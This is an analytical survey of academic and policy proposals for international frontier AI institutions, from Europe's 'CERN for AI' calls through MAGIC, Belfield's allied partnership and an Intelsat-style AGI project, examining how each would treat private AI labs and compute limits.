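# International frontier AI institutions: how academic proposals treat private labs outside the project

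## European calls for a public AI laboratory, 2018 to 2023

An international frontier AI institution is a body through which several countries would build the most capable AI systems together, or share access to them. Researchers have proposed such bodies since the late 2010s, often calling them a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. They disagree about what should happen to the companies that already build these systems, and a few would ban those companies from building them.

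Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of it comes from private labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly because of the cost. Training a model means calculating its weights, the numbers it learns, and this takes a vast number of arithmetic operations. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), that carry out many of those operations at once. Jenia Jitsev, who leads a research group at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, said in Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) that even fairly small training runs quickly need 300,000 GPU hours. That is 34 years on a single GPU, or under two weeks on a thousand GPUs sharing the work perfectly.

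Frontier training runs are far larger. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that one Anthropic-Amazon data centre has a capital cost of $35 billion.

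No university can pay for that, and few governments would want to do it alone, so people cite CERN as a model. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953, and CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members today. They share the cost of machines such as the Large Hadron Collider. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says this pooling allowed research on a scale that no single country could have reached.

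Whether CERN is "exclusive" depends on what one means by the word. It can refer to any of four questions, and under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) the answers come apart:

1. Who may join? Rules about this are membership limits. A state from outside the founding group needs the unanimous consent of the existing members.
2. Who may use the results? CERN has to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. More than 600 institutes and universities around the world use its facilities.
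3. Does the institution compete with others in the field? CERN's laboratories have to co-operate with laboratories in the member states and try not to duplicate their work.
4. May anyone else still do the same work? Yes. CERN has no sole right to do particle physics. An AI project with a sole right to develop frontier AI would have exclusivity, and the rule behind it would be a ban on outside development.

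An institution can restrict its membership and still leave outsiders free to work. This was easy for CERN's founders because no company was racing them to build a proton synchrotron, so they had no competitor to beat or stop. A CERN for AI would start behind private labs with much larger computers. Chatham House expects that a public institute for AI safety research would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about them.

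The name "CERN for AI" covers proposals with different aims. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes versions aimed at public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and another aimed at learning to control AI systems. The AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), also modelled partly on CERN, would get its models through agreements with leading developers.

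### CLAIRE's network and hub

The early calls came mostly from Europe and were motivated more by fear of falling behind than by fear of catastrophe. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) covers three of them: a call for a CERN for AI by Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, and two open letters from European researchers. One letter launched ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which concentrates on machine learning. The other launched CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, in June 2018.

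In *A European Vision for AI*, CLAIRE's founders, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, proposed a network of existing and new laboratories across Europe that would agree on research questions and work on them jointly. Some laboratories would become Centres of Excellence and lead the network in their region. A new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub, would hold a large computer centre, robotics laboratories, test sites for technologies such as autonomous transport, and a store of datasets open to researchers across Europe. In a shorter summary, CLAIRE described the computer centre as "Google-scale". It put total funding at roughly CERN's level for at least ten years, to come from the EU, national governments and industry.

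The hub would have support staff but no permanent scientists. Researchers would visit for a limited period, use equipment they could not get at home, and go back. Hoos told Riksen (2018), in *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene*, that a new elite institute would pull good people away and deprive European countries of their AI leaders. Frank van Harmelen, a supporter in Amsterdam, told Riksen that, given the cost, it made no sense to build Google-scale infrastructure in country after country.

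Hoos and colleagues wanted the confederation to cover "all of AI", including automated reasoning, planning, search and robotics, and they listed healthcare and agriculture among the applications. This was not yet a plan to build frontier AI in the present sense. They also thought that AI needed a single experimental facility less than physics did, which is slightly at odds with the request for a Google-scale one.

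Critics objected to the idea of a central hub. By February 2020 the European Commission was considering a "lighthouse centre" for AI research, and Hoos told Times Higher Education (*Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, 2020) that CLAIRE had in mind an institute hosting up to 800 researchers. ELLIS preferred a network with several sites, like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. ELLIS's scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, doubted that any single organisation could meet all the needs people were grouping under AI. A government might also fear that a hub in another country would undercut its own AI strategy.

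Hoos replied that Europe needed critical mass, that CLAIRE wanted a network as well as a hub, and that temporary placements would let scholars keep their posts at home. This addresses the brain drain but does less to answer Diaconu's point about breadth, and some country would still have to host the hub. In *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, a later interview with Scholl, Hoos instead argued for proximity, saying that CERN is also a place where people exchange ideas and that the pandemic had shown how much easier this is in person.

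In June 2023, Hoos and Irgens made a better argument for concentration in CLAIRE's statement *AI made in Europe*. They wrote that Europe had spread its money over many modest investments with little result, and that leadership in generative AI now required unified computing infrastructure on a scale that Europe lacked in both the public and private sectors. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that dispersal was the problem, because Europe may have spent too little. Times Higher Education reported Commission figures for 2016 of €3.2 billion in European investment in AI research and innovation, against €12.1 billion in North America.

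Most of the 2023 statement concerns the growing dependence of European industry and public services on AI controlled by a small set of companies based outside Europe. Hoos and Irgens compared this to the 1990s, when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome and a public effort kept the knowledge broadly available. They wrote that AI was likewise "too important to leave to industry alone".

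The genome comparison fits their proposal in that nobody shut Celera down and companies could use the public results. The timing differs, though, because the public genome project began in 1990, eight years before Celera existed, while a public AI laboratory would have to catch up with companies already ahead. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos responded to this problem with the example of Airbus, which most experts had expected to lose to Boeing. In the same interview, he put the cost at approximately €10 billion and described a wider membership than in 2018, with a centre in Europe that would be "open to the whole world". Hoos and Irgens, whose confederation is now called CAIRNE, were still calling for a single centre in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

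### LAION's petition

At the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, proposed a facility for training large general-purpose models in public. *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called for an international, publicly funded supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, enough hardware to compete at the frontier. JUWELS, Germany's largest scientific supercomputer, had about 4,000 GPUs at the time (Hahn, *Open-source AI*), and Meta's Llama 3.1 run a year later used about a sixth of the number LAION requested.

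The facility would release its models as open source and let researchers examine the training data. Companies like OpenAI mostly let outsiders query a model through a programming interface, which is enough to use it but not to study how it works. A small firm or a public agency with access to the weights could adapt a model to its own needs and keep its data private.

Schuhmann and colleagues addressed their petition to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. LAION's own page adds "other willing countries", but the version posted for signature on openPetition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), does not. Neither version excludes any country. Since anyone could download the models, membership would mostly decide who paid and who governed. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted experts to run the machines and "democratically elected institutions" in the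 participating nations to oversee them. They did not discuss votes or budget shares, as CERN's founders had.

The petition drew 3,627 signatures. In its first weeks, The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* had reported a goal of 10,000. openPetition lists the petition as failed and never submitted by the petitioner, although a timeline on the same page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023.

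A commenter on the petition's page, who signed as Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon, agreed that researchers needed such a facility but objected that LAION had oversold large language models. The commenter considered them too untruthful for most applications, a doubt that has held up poorly. The commenter also wanted a greater diversity of approaches, which would have fit CLAIRE's 2018 plan.

#### The argument against slowing down

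Schuhmann and colleagues were also answering an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a pause in training the largest models. They argued that a slowdown would not achieve its aim, because companies and states would carry on "in the dark" and public researchers would lose their ability to scrutinise advanced systems. They thought it would be safer to do the research in the open, with safety laboratories attached.

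The strength of this argument depends on what a pause would have stopped. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause only on models larger than GPT-4 and left other AI research alone, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Public researchers would have lost little, since by LAION's own account they had no machine on industry's scale. A frontier training run is also harder to hide than a piece of software, though a determined state could presumably hide one. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to the estimate in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), and a run like that needs a data centre full of chips.

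LAION had a stronger argument about secrecy that already existed. Hahn noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training data, so independent safety researchers had little to work with whether or not there was a pause.

#### The risk in open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Another commenter on openPetition asked whether every human should have an intelligence at home that could help to engineer something lethal. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives a related warning that joint safety research on the CERN model could spread dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Its proposed remedies include careful membership restrictions and information security, nearly the opposite of what LAION wanted.

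LAION's petition proposed safety laboratories with security levels, like those of biological laboratories, where high-risk work would take place under rules set by democratic institutions. But it included no test for when a finished model is too dangerous to release. A month later, LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament* proposed that the highest-risk systems, "identified by broad scientific consensus", be tested in a sandbox with robust security controls. That standard would be hard to meet because experts in the field disagree so much about risk.

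The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. A public laboratory's releases would therefore add much danger only if its models were more capable than the open-weight models other developers were releasing. LAION's proposed facility, with 100,000 of the best chips of 2023, might well have had such a lead for a while.

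### What the two groups asked of companies

CLAIRE and LAION both wanted a public alternative so that nobody would have to depend on private companies. Neither asked for a ban on outside development or a cap on what a company may train.

CLAIRE's 2018 vision proposes an "AI manifesto", modelled on the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, that would set "limits of responsible use" and anticipate the consequences of creating human-level AI. This is the nearest the vision comes to a limit on private labs, but the manifesto would not be binding and would address how AI is used, not who may develop it. Elsewhere, CLAIRE's documents treat companies as partners and customers. Its *FAQ* gives them a "vital role" and says the aim is public research on a par with industry's. Companies would help fund the confederation and would get its results quickly. Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, personally signed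 the Future of Life Institute's letter supporting a temporary limit on every developer, but such a limit never became part of the plan for the hub.

LAION used harsher language. In the version for signature, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote of the "technological monopoly" of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, but they proposed nothing that would stop the three companies from continuing their work. The regulations they mentioned were for the facility's own safety laboratories. In *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (April 2023), LAION accepted that the EU's AI Act should put requirements on large models in proportion to their risk, and asked for exemptions for open-source models where appropriate. Hoos and Irgens both signed it. Such requirements could burden a private lab, but it could meet them and continue development.

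Alek Tarkowski, in Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), also read the petition as a call for governments to build something of their own as well as regulate and possibly curb commercial AI.

A public alternative reduces dependence only while it is good enough for people to choose it, and keeping it that good gets more expensive every year. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. If LAION had got its 100,000 accelerators in 2023, and all were H100s, it would have had about 6 percent of that.

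## The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed in July 2023

CLAIRE and LAION wanted a public laboratory so that Europe would depend less on private labs. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* described a Frontier AI Collaborative that might be one of those labs' customers. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind wrote the paper with eight others. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also a contractor there. The other six came from universities: Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal from Oxford, Yoshua Bengio from Montréal, Allison Carnegie from Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury from Harvard and Margaret Levi from Stanford.

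Five of the paper's eleven authors had ties to a private lab, which may be relevant because the paper leaves private labs free to continue their work. These ties probably explain less than they seem to, because a proposal to license the labs, published a month later, also had authors from industry.

### Eight functions and four institutions

Many people who called for international AI governance in 2023 proposed an AI version of an existing organisation. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, an announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Ho (2023) considered such analogies a useful start but warned that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. The paper therefore begins with the jobs that need doing.

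Ho and colleagues list eight of these functions. Four concern research and technology: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. In a table, Ho and colleagues mark each function "yes", "no" or "maybe" against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks.

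"International Institutions for Advanced AI" rates developing frontier AI as a "maybe" for three functions and a "no" for harmonising regulation. It rates distributing access as a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology. The paper therefore gives only lukewarm support to a CERN for AI that builds frontier models, and firmer support to giving more countries access to frontier AI.

They then group the functions into four model institutions:

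- The Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might check compliance.
- The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop frontier AI and distribute it.
- The AI Safety Project would research how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse.

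Existing organisations could take on some of this work, and the authors don't claim that their grouping is the best one.

The Commission matters least to private labs, although it would need experts who work at the cutting edge, many of whom the labs employ. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" expresses doubt that the Commission could reach a consensus, because there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Governments might also distort the findings to serve their own interests. The paper suggests that the Commission publish research agendas, hold conferences and keep some distance between its experts and policymakers. If that proved too slow, less formal advisory panels might work better.

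### What the Collaborative would do

The Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership. It could pay private labs for access to their models, fund them to develop something suitable, or build systems of its own. Buying access would take negotiators and a budget for contracts, while building frontier models would take something like the machines LAION had asked for. Ho and colleagues lean towards using technology that industry already has, because development is so expensive.

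The Collaborative's first aim would be to serve people whose needs commercial AI does not meet. A private lab's model may handle their language badly, reflect other people's values, or be too expensive. Labs also restrict access to their models to prevent imitation, which can rule out socially useful applications that need deeper access. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, set fairer prices, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need.

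"International Institutions for Advanced AI" acknowledges that lack of access is only one obstacle keeping poor countries from benefiting from AI. A Collaborative would also have to support education, infrastructure and local companies. That would take a lot of money, and the paper leaves open whether a Collaborative would do more good than other development programmes.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" called the second aim more speculative. The Collaborative would give a broad coalition of countries legitimate access to powerful AI, and could offer it as a reward for accepting rules such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong technology might also ease a race between states, because each would lose less by falling behind. Experts could use the Collaborative's models to study threats early, repair security flaws in critical infrastructure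 and detect disinformation. According to the paper, these defences would probably matter most if training became cheap enough for many people to build dangerous models. It cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

The two aims call for different technology. A model somewhat behind the frontier could help a rural clinic a great deal, but a government won't give up military options for something it can get elsewhere. Private labs would remain in business, so a government could refuse the Collaborative's rules and buy from them instead. Offering technology as a reward for accepting the rules would work only if the Collaborative's technology were better or cheaper than the labs', or if the labs' home governments restricted sales to countries that stayed out.

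Better technology, however, is also more dangerous if it spreads. A model that can find and repair security flaws can also help an attacker find them, and models are easy to copy. Ho described a "difficult tension" between sharing the benefits of AI and preventing dangerous systems from spreading. The paper proposes a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and tight restrictions on moving model weights. It adds that it may also be necessary to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or to admit only states that take part in a governance regime.

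The paper proposes limits on membership in the Collaborative but no ban on outside development. An excluded state would lose access to the Collaborative's models, but neither its companies nor OpenAI would have to stop training new models.

### Vaccines, reactor fuel and the Atomic Development Authority

Ho and colleagues name several precedents for the Collaborative, and these treat private industry in quite different ways. One is Gavi, a vaccine partnership founded in 2000. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, reports that Gavi supplies vaccines at affordable prices and has a 28-member board. Vaccine manufacturers hold two of the seats. In Health Policy Watch's *Interview With Seth Berkley, CEO Of Gavi, The Vaccine Alliance*, Berkley said that a key part of Gavi's job was to shape the market by pooling demand from the world's poorest countries.

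Gavi can commit to buying a product before it exists. In 2009 Gavi, the World Bank and several donors launched an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, a promise to buy suitable vaccines if companies made them. An AI version might be a promise to pay for a model that works well in a language the labs neglect. The comparison is good for that purpose, but AI models can be copied over the internet and can do more harm than vaccines in the wrong hands.

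The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) fuel bank is closer to the idea of access as a reward, because countries must accept safeguards to use it. It holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA says can make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. A country can buy from it only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its other supplies and it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens its nuclear programme to inspection. The bank must not distort the commercial market, and the IAEA says it doesn't affect members' rights to develop their own fuel facilities.

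The Atomic Development Authority, proposed after the Second World War but never created, would have been very different. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) tells its history. (Dafoe also co-wrote the 2023 paper.) In early 1946 a US State Department committee asked consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to work out a policy for atomic energy. Their *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March, proposed an international agency with "exclusive jurisdiction to conduct all intrinsically dangerous operations". Nobody else could have mined uranium, enriched it, run reactors that made plutonium or done research on atomic explosives.

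In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Oppenheimer's group argued that competition between nations over uranium was itself dangerous and that inspectors could not police it. Cheating would be much easier to recognise if only the Authority could open uranium mines, because anyone else's mine would be a danger signal and nobody would have to work out what the ore was for. The group also thought that an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to notice new dangers.

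But the consultants did not want a monopoly over the whole field, which they thought "would be hard to live under". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves a good deal to nations and companies, including radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors. Companies could also generate electricity using "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought unsuitable for bombs. They estimated that about half of atomic power would be an international monopoly and the other half could be open to competition.

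The United States presented a revised version in June 1946. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, had changed the plan to leave mining and refining to private industry and to punish violators swiftly, without a Security Council veto. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal, and by December the talks had failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world.

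Ho and colleagues cite the Authority as an example of an organisation that holds and controls powerful technology, but they don't carry over its monopoly or explain why. One likely reason is that the Authority had no private bomb makers to close down. Zaidi and Dafoe had already noted that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies were developing most AI and would probably keep advancing it whatever governments did.

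The Collaborative would make a monopoly over frontier AI harder to set up, but it doesn't address Oppenheimer's argument about detection. Outside companies could still legally carry out large training runs, so someone would have to inspect those runs to find out whether they were dangerous. MAGIC, a proposal from later in 2023, would bring back the monopoly.

The history also shows that safe work can be hard to separate from dangerous work. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing, as the consultants understood it, turned out to be technically impossible, although some of the best physicists of the time had endorsed it. The Collaborative would have to make a similar distinction for general-purpose models before it gave its members "safe" technology.

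### Standards and certification

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* leaves restraint of private labs to the separate Governance Organization, which would mainly set standards for advanced models and help national regulators apply them. It might also monitor compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres.

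Controls on inputs could go further, because a lab without chips cannot train a model. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The paper presents such controls as a way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to make monitoring easier. It does not propose reserving the chips for the Collaborative, and a lab that met the standards could go on developing frontier AI.

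The authors had doubts about this institution too. International standards take a long time to agree, while a frontier model could be outdated and widely available within a year. They suggested working with faster expert bodies and, for urgent risks, starting with a small group of frontier states. Countries might also refuse to join, or fear that inspectors would pass secrets to rivals. To encourage membership, the authors proposed technical help, access to computing power or to the Collaborative's models, and restrictions on AI imports from countries that stayed out. Automated monitoring of large training runs might protect some secrets.

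*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) described a system of this kind in much more detail. Its twelve authors included Ho, Carnegie and two Microsoft employees. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the international standards and be able to enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

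Sanctions often fail because each country hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default.

Private labs would deal with their national regulator, which would issue three kinds of licence:

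- A model would need a licence if its training compute exceeded a threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations. The developer would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware in advance.
- A company that trained such models would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
- A data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

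The two example thresholds are roughly consistent, since a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

The proposal by Trager and colleagues is much tougher on private labs than anything in the July paper. A regulator could refuse a licence, and they mention a strict cap on training compute, which would affect only the leading companies. But no company would have exclusive rights to build frontier AI, because any that qualified could do so. Leaving inspection to national authorities should also reassure the labs and their governments, because foreign officials would see less of their technology. Smaller states could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

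The authors cite aviation as evidence that such a system can work. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold, though better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. The authors also report that 76 percent of countries complied with international standards against money laundering in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

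The greater difficulty is that the system needs the largest markets. Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter version could unravel if a few of them left, and that software is harder to stop at a border than goods. A large country with its own chips, labs and customers might decide it could manage without a certificate. The threat of exclusion is much stronger for smaller countries. It would also make the Collaborative's reward more valuable, because states that refused the rules could no longer rely on the open market.

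### The CERN analogy and the AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project is the proposal in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together to study how to make AI safe, and give them a great deal of computing power and skilled engineers. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be intergovernmental. The paper expects the American and British governments to start it with private labs and civil society groups, and favors a broad membership in the long run. The Project would publish its safety findings for everyone, while its members could own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

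Unlike CERN, which owns the machines its researchers use, the AI Safety Project would study models owned by private labs. The labs might well refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, learn how the company had trained it, or use its answers to build an imitation. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and giving each researcher only as much access as the work requires. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities through a programming interface, and those who study its internal workings may be able to use an older, less sensitive model.

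That compromise is sensible for much of the research, but it leaves the labs in a strong position. New dangers are likely to appear first in the newest models, which companies have the most reason to withhold. Ho warned that the Project might not get adequate access from all the relevant developers.

The Project might also draw safety researchers away from private labs. The paper says that some safety research is best done close to development, where researchers can see how engineers build the systems, and that labs need their own safety experts. It proposes offering the labs' researchers dual appointments or advisory roles. This would keep expertise inside the companies, but some of the Project's staff would be studying their employer's products.

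Ho and colleagues write that the Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and, with more funding, could become a world-leading Safety Project. If it also built its own frontier models, its researchers would no longer need a private lab's permission to study one. Its members would then have to pay for those models and keep them from being stolen.

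## Proposals to reserve frontier development for one project, 2023 to 2026

The proposals of summer 2023 let private labs keep building frontier AI, in some cases under licence. In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed to stop them by making one consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, meaning systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

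Not everyone who supports a large joint project wants to reserve frontier development for it. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, leaves open whether a "CERN for AI" should absorb existing AI development or work alongside it.

### MAGIC

Exclusivity is the first of MAGIC's four principles, ahead of safety, security and collective support. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that many oversight schemes test a model after a company has built it, but a powerful system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so somebody must be able to abort the run. They conclude that one closely watched facility should do all the training. This conclusion is a bit hasty, because a regulator with staff inside each lab could also abort a run. Oppenheimer's argument about detection supports a monopoly better, since any large training run outside MAGIC would be obviously illegal.

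The ban would work through a treaty requiring each member country to outlaw training runs above a set amount of compute and to order the cloud providers on its territory to block them. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that providers already track the size of runs for ordinary business reasons. Members would check on one another. Later they would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. One weakness is that some of the biggest cloud providers, such as Google, are also AI developers, so governments would be relying on them to block their own training runs.

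The suggested cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, which Trager and colleagues had used as an example of a licensing threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap, for GPT-4, which was already on the market. The cap would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor and everyone else from catching up with GPT-4. MAGIC itself would begin with models of about GPT-4's level and make them more capable only after proving them safe.

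A cap on compute limits what a model can do only as long as algorithms don't improve. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls a little over threefold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, but if better algorithms alone cut the necessary compute to a third each year, a developer could match GPT-4 after three years with about 7×10²³ FLOP, which is under the cap.

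MAGIC would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold performance at its original level. After six years the cap would be about 1.4×10²¹ FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that much computation in about 40 days.

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise the problem and say that MAGIC should lower the threshold over time, but this would make enforcement harder. They cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model in 2023. Governments could monitor 30 organisations, but not everyone who owns one good chip.

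Any country could join the moratorium and share in the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. Only a small group of vetted scientists would work on the advanced systems, inside a facility cut off from the internet. They could go to prison for leaking and would have to agree not to do similar work elsewhere after they left. Private labs could still make specialised products, such as software for medical imaging or fraud detection.

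The precedents are weaker than the plan needs. CERN and ITER have no legal monopoly, but hardly anyone else could pay for their machines. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It was hidden from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Their best example is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Industry had a substitute to sell in that case, whereas the safer kinds of AI that MAGIC would develop did not exist yet, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that evidence for them was thin.

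They also say that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. In their scenario, the United States and a few other countries impose national bans first and then build a treaty on them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) followed a month later with draft text for a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares such monopolies to the postwar plans for atomic energy and finds some of the same obstacles. It is unclear whether states would agree to a worldwide halt or accept the monitoring it requires.

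### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wanted to concentrate frontier development in much the same way, but without a ban. In the paper that gives the GPT-4 figure, written in September 2024 and posted in 2025, he proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work, allied governments share the cost and the United States has first access. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

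Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. China would stay out, because the risk of espionage is too high.

The case for including companies is mostly financial. Belfield thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies and their investors were already willing to spend heavily. Buying the labs would cost governments trillions, and seizing them would lead to years of lawsuits, so the partnership would let the labs keep making a profit.

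He then ranks three kinds of project (private, national and US-led allied) on seven properties:

| What the project should be | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Protected against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Careful to test before release | Allied | National | Private |
| Free of pressure to race | Allied | Private | National |
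| Unlikely to cause conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard for its owners to abuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first in five of the table's seven rows. But the rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show the size of the gaps. Third place for feasibility could mean that the project would be somewhat harder to set up, or that it will never happen, in which case the other six rows don't matter. Private development ranks above a national project in four rows, so the table gives only weak support for starting a national project if a government fails to persuade its allies.

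A lab that stayed out of the partnership would see little change at first. The partnership would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, much as Gavi's donors promised to buy vaccines, and use them to train a pilot model. If the pilot went well, the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield says this would not mean "banning" private developers from frontier training. Instead, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps at some point only to the partnership. Older chips would go to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. A lab outside could train models below the frontier or build on the partnership's models.

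For that lab, the difference from a ban is mainly legal, but it matters because the lab could lawfully reach the frontier if it found a better algorithm or linked together enough older chips. The leading labs also have many chips already, so limits on new sales would probably take years to push them off the frontier. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to train models across scattered data centres.

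### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He modelled it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's member countries were shareholders and voted in proportion to their investment. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the political bargain as one in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project from day to day. Forethought calls the series closer to work in progress than its usual publications and does not plan to pursue it.

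The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Others could join later, including China. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. It would own the models, though its members could vote to give a company the commercial rights. A lab that failed to win the contract could still buy shares and collect profits.

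Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent and countries in good standing 10 percent, leaving 23 percent for later buyers. If companies bought all of that 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions such as releasing a model's weights. As a safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but his draft treaty omits this condition.

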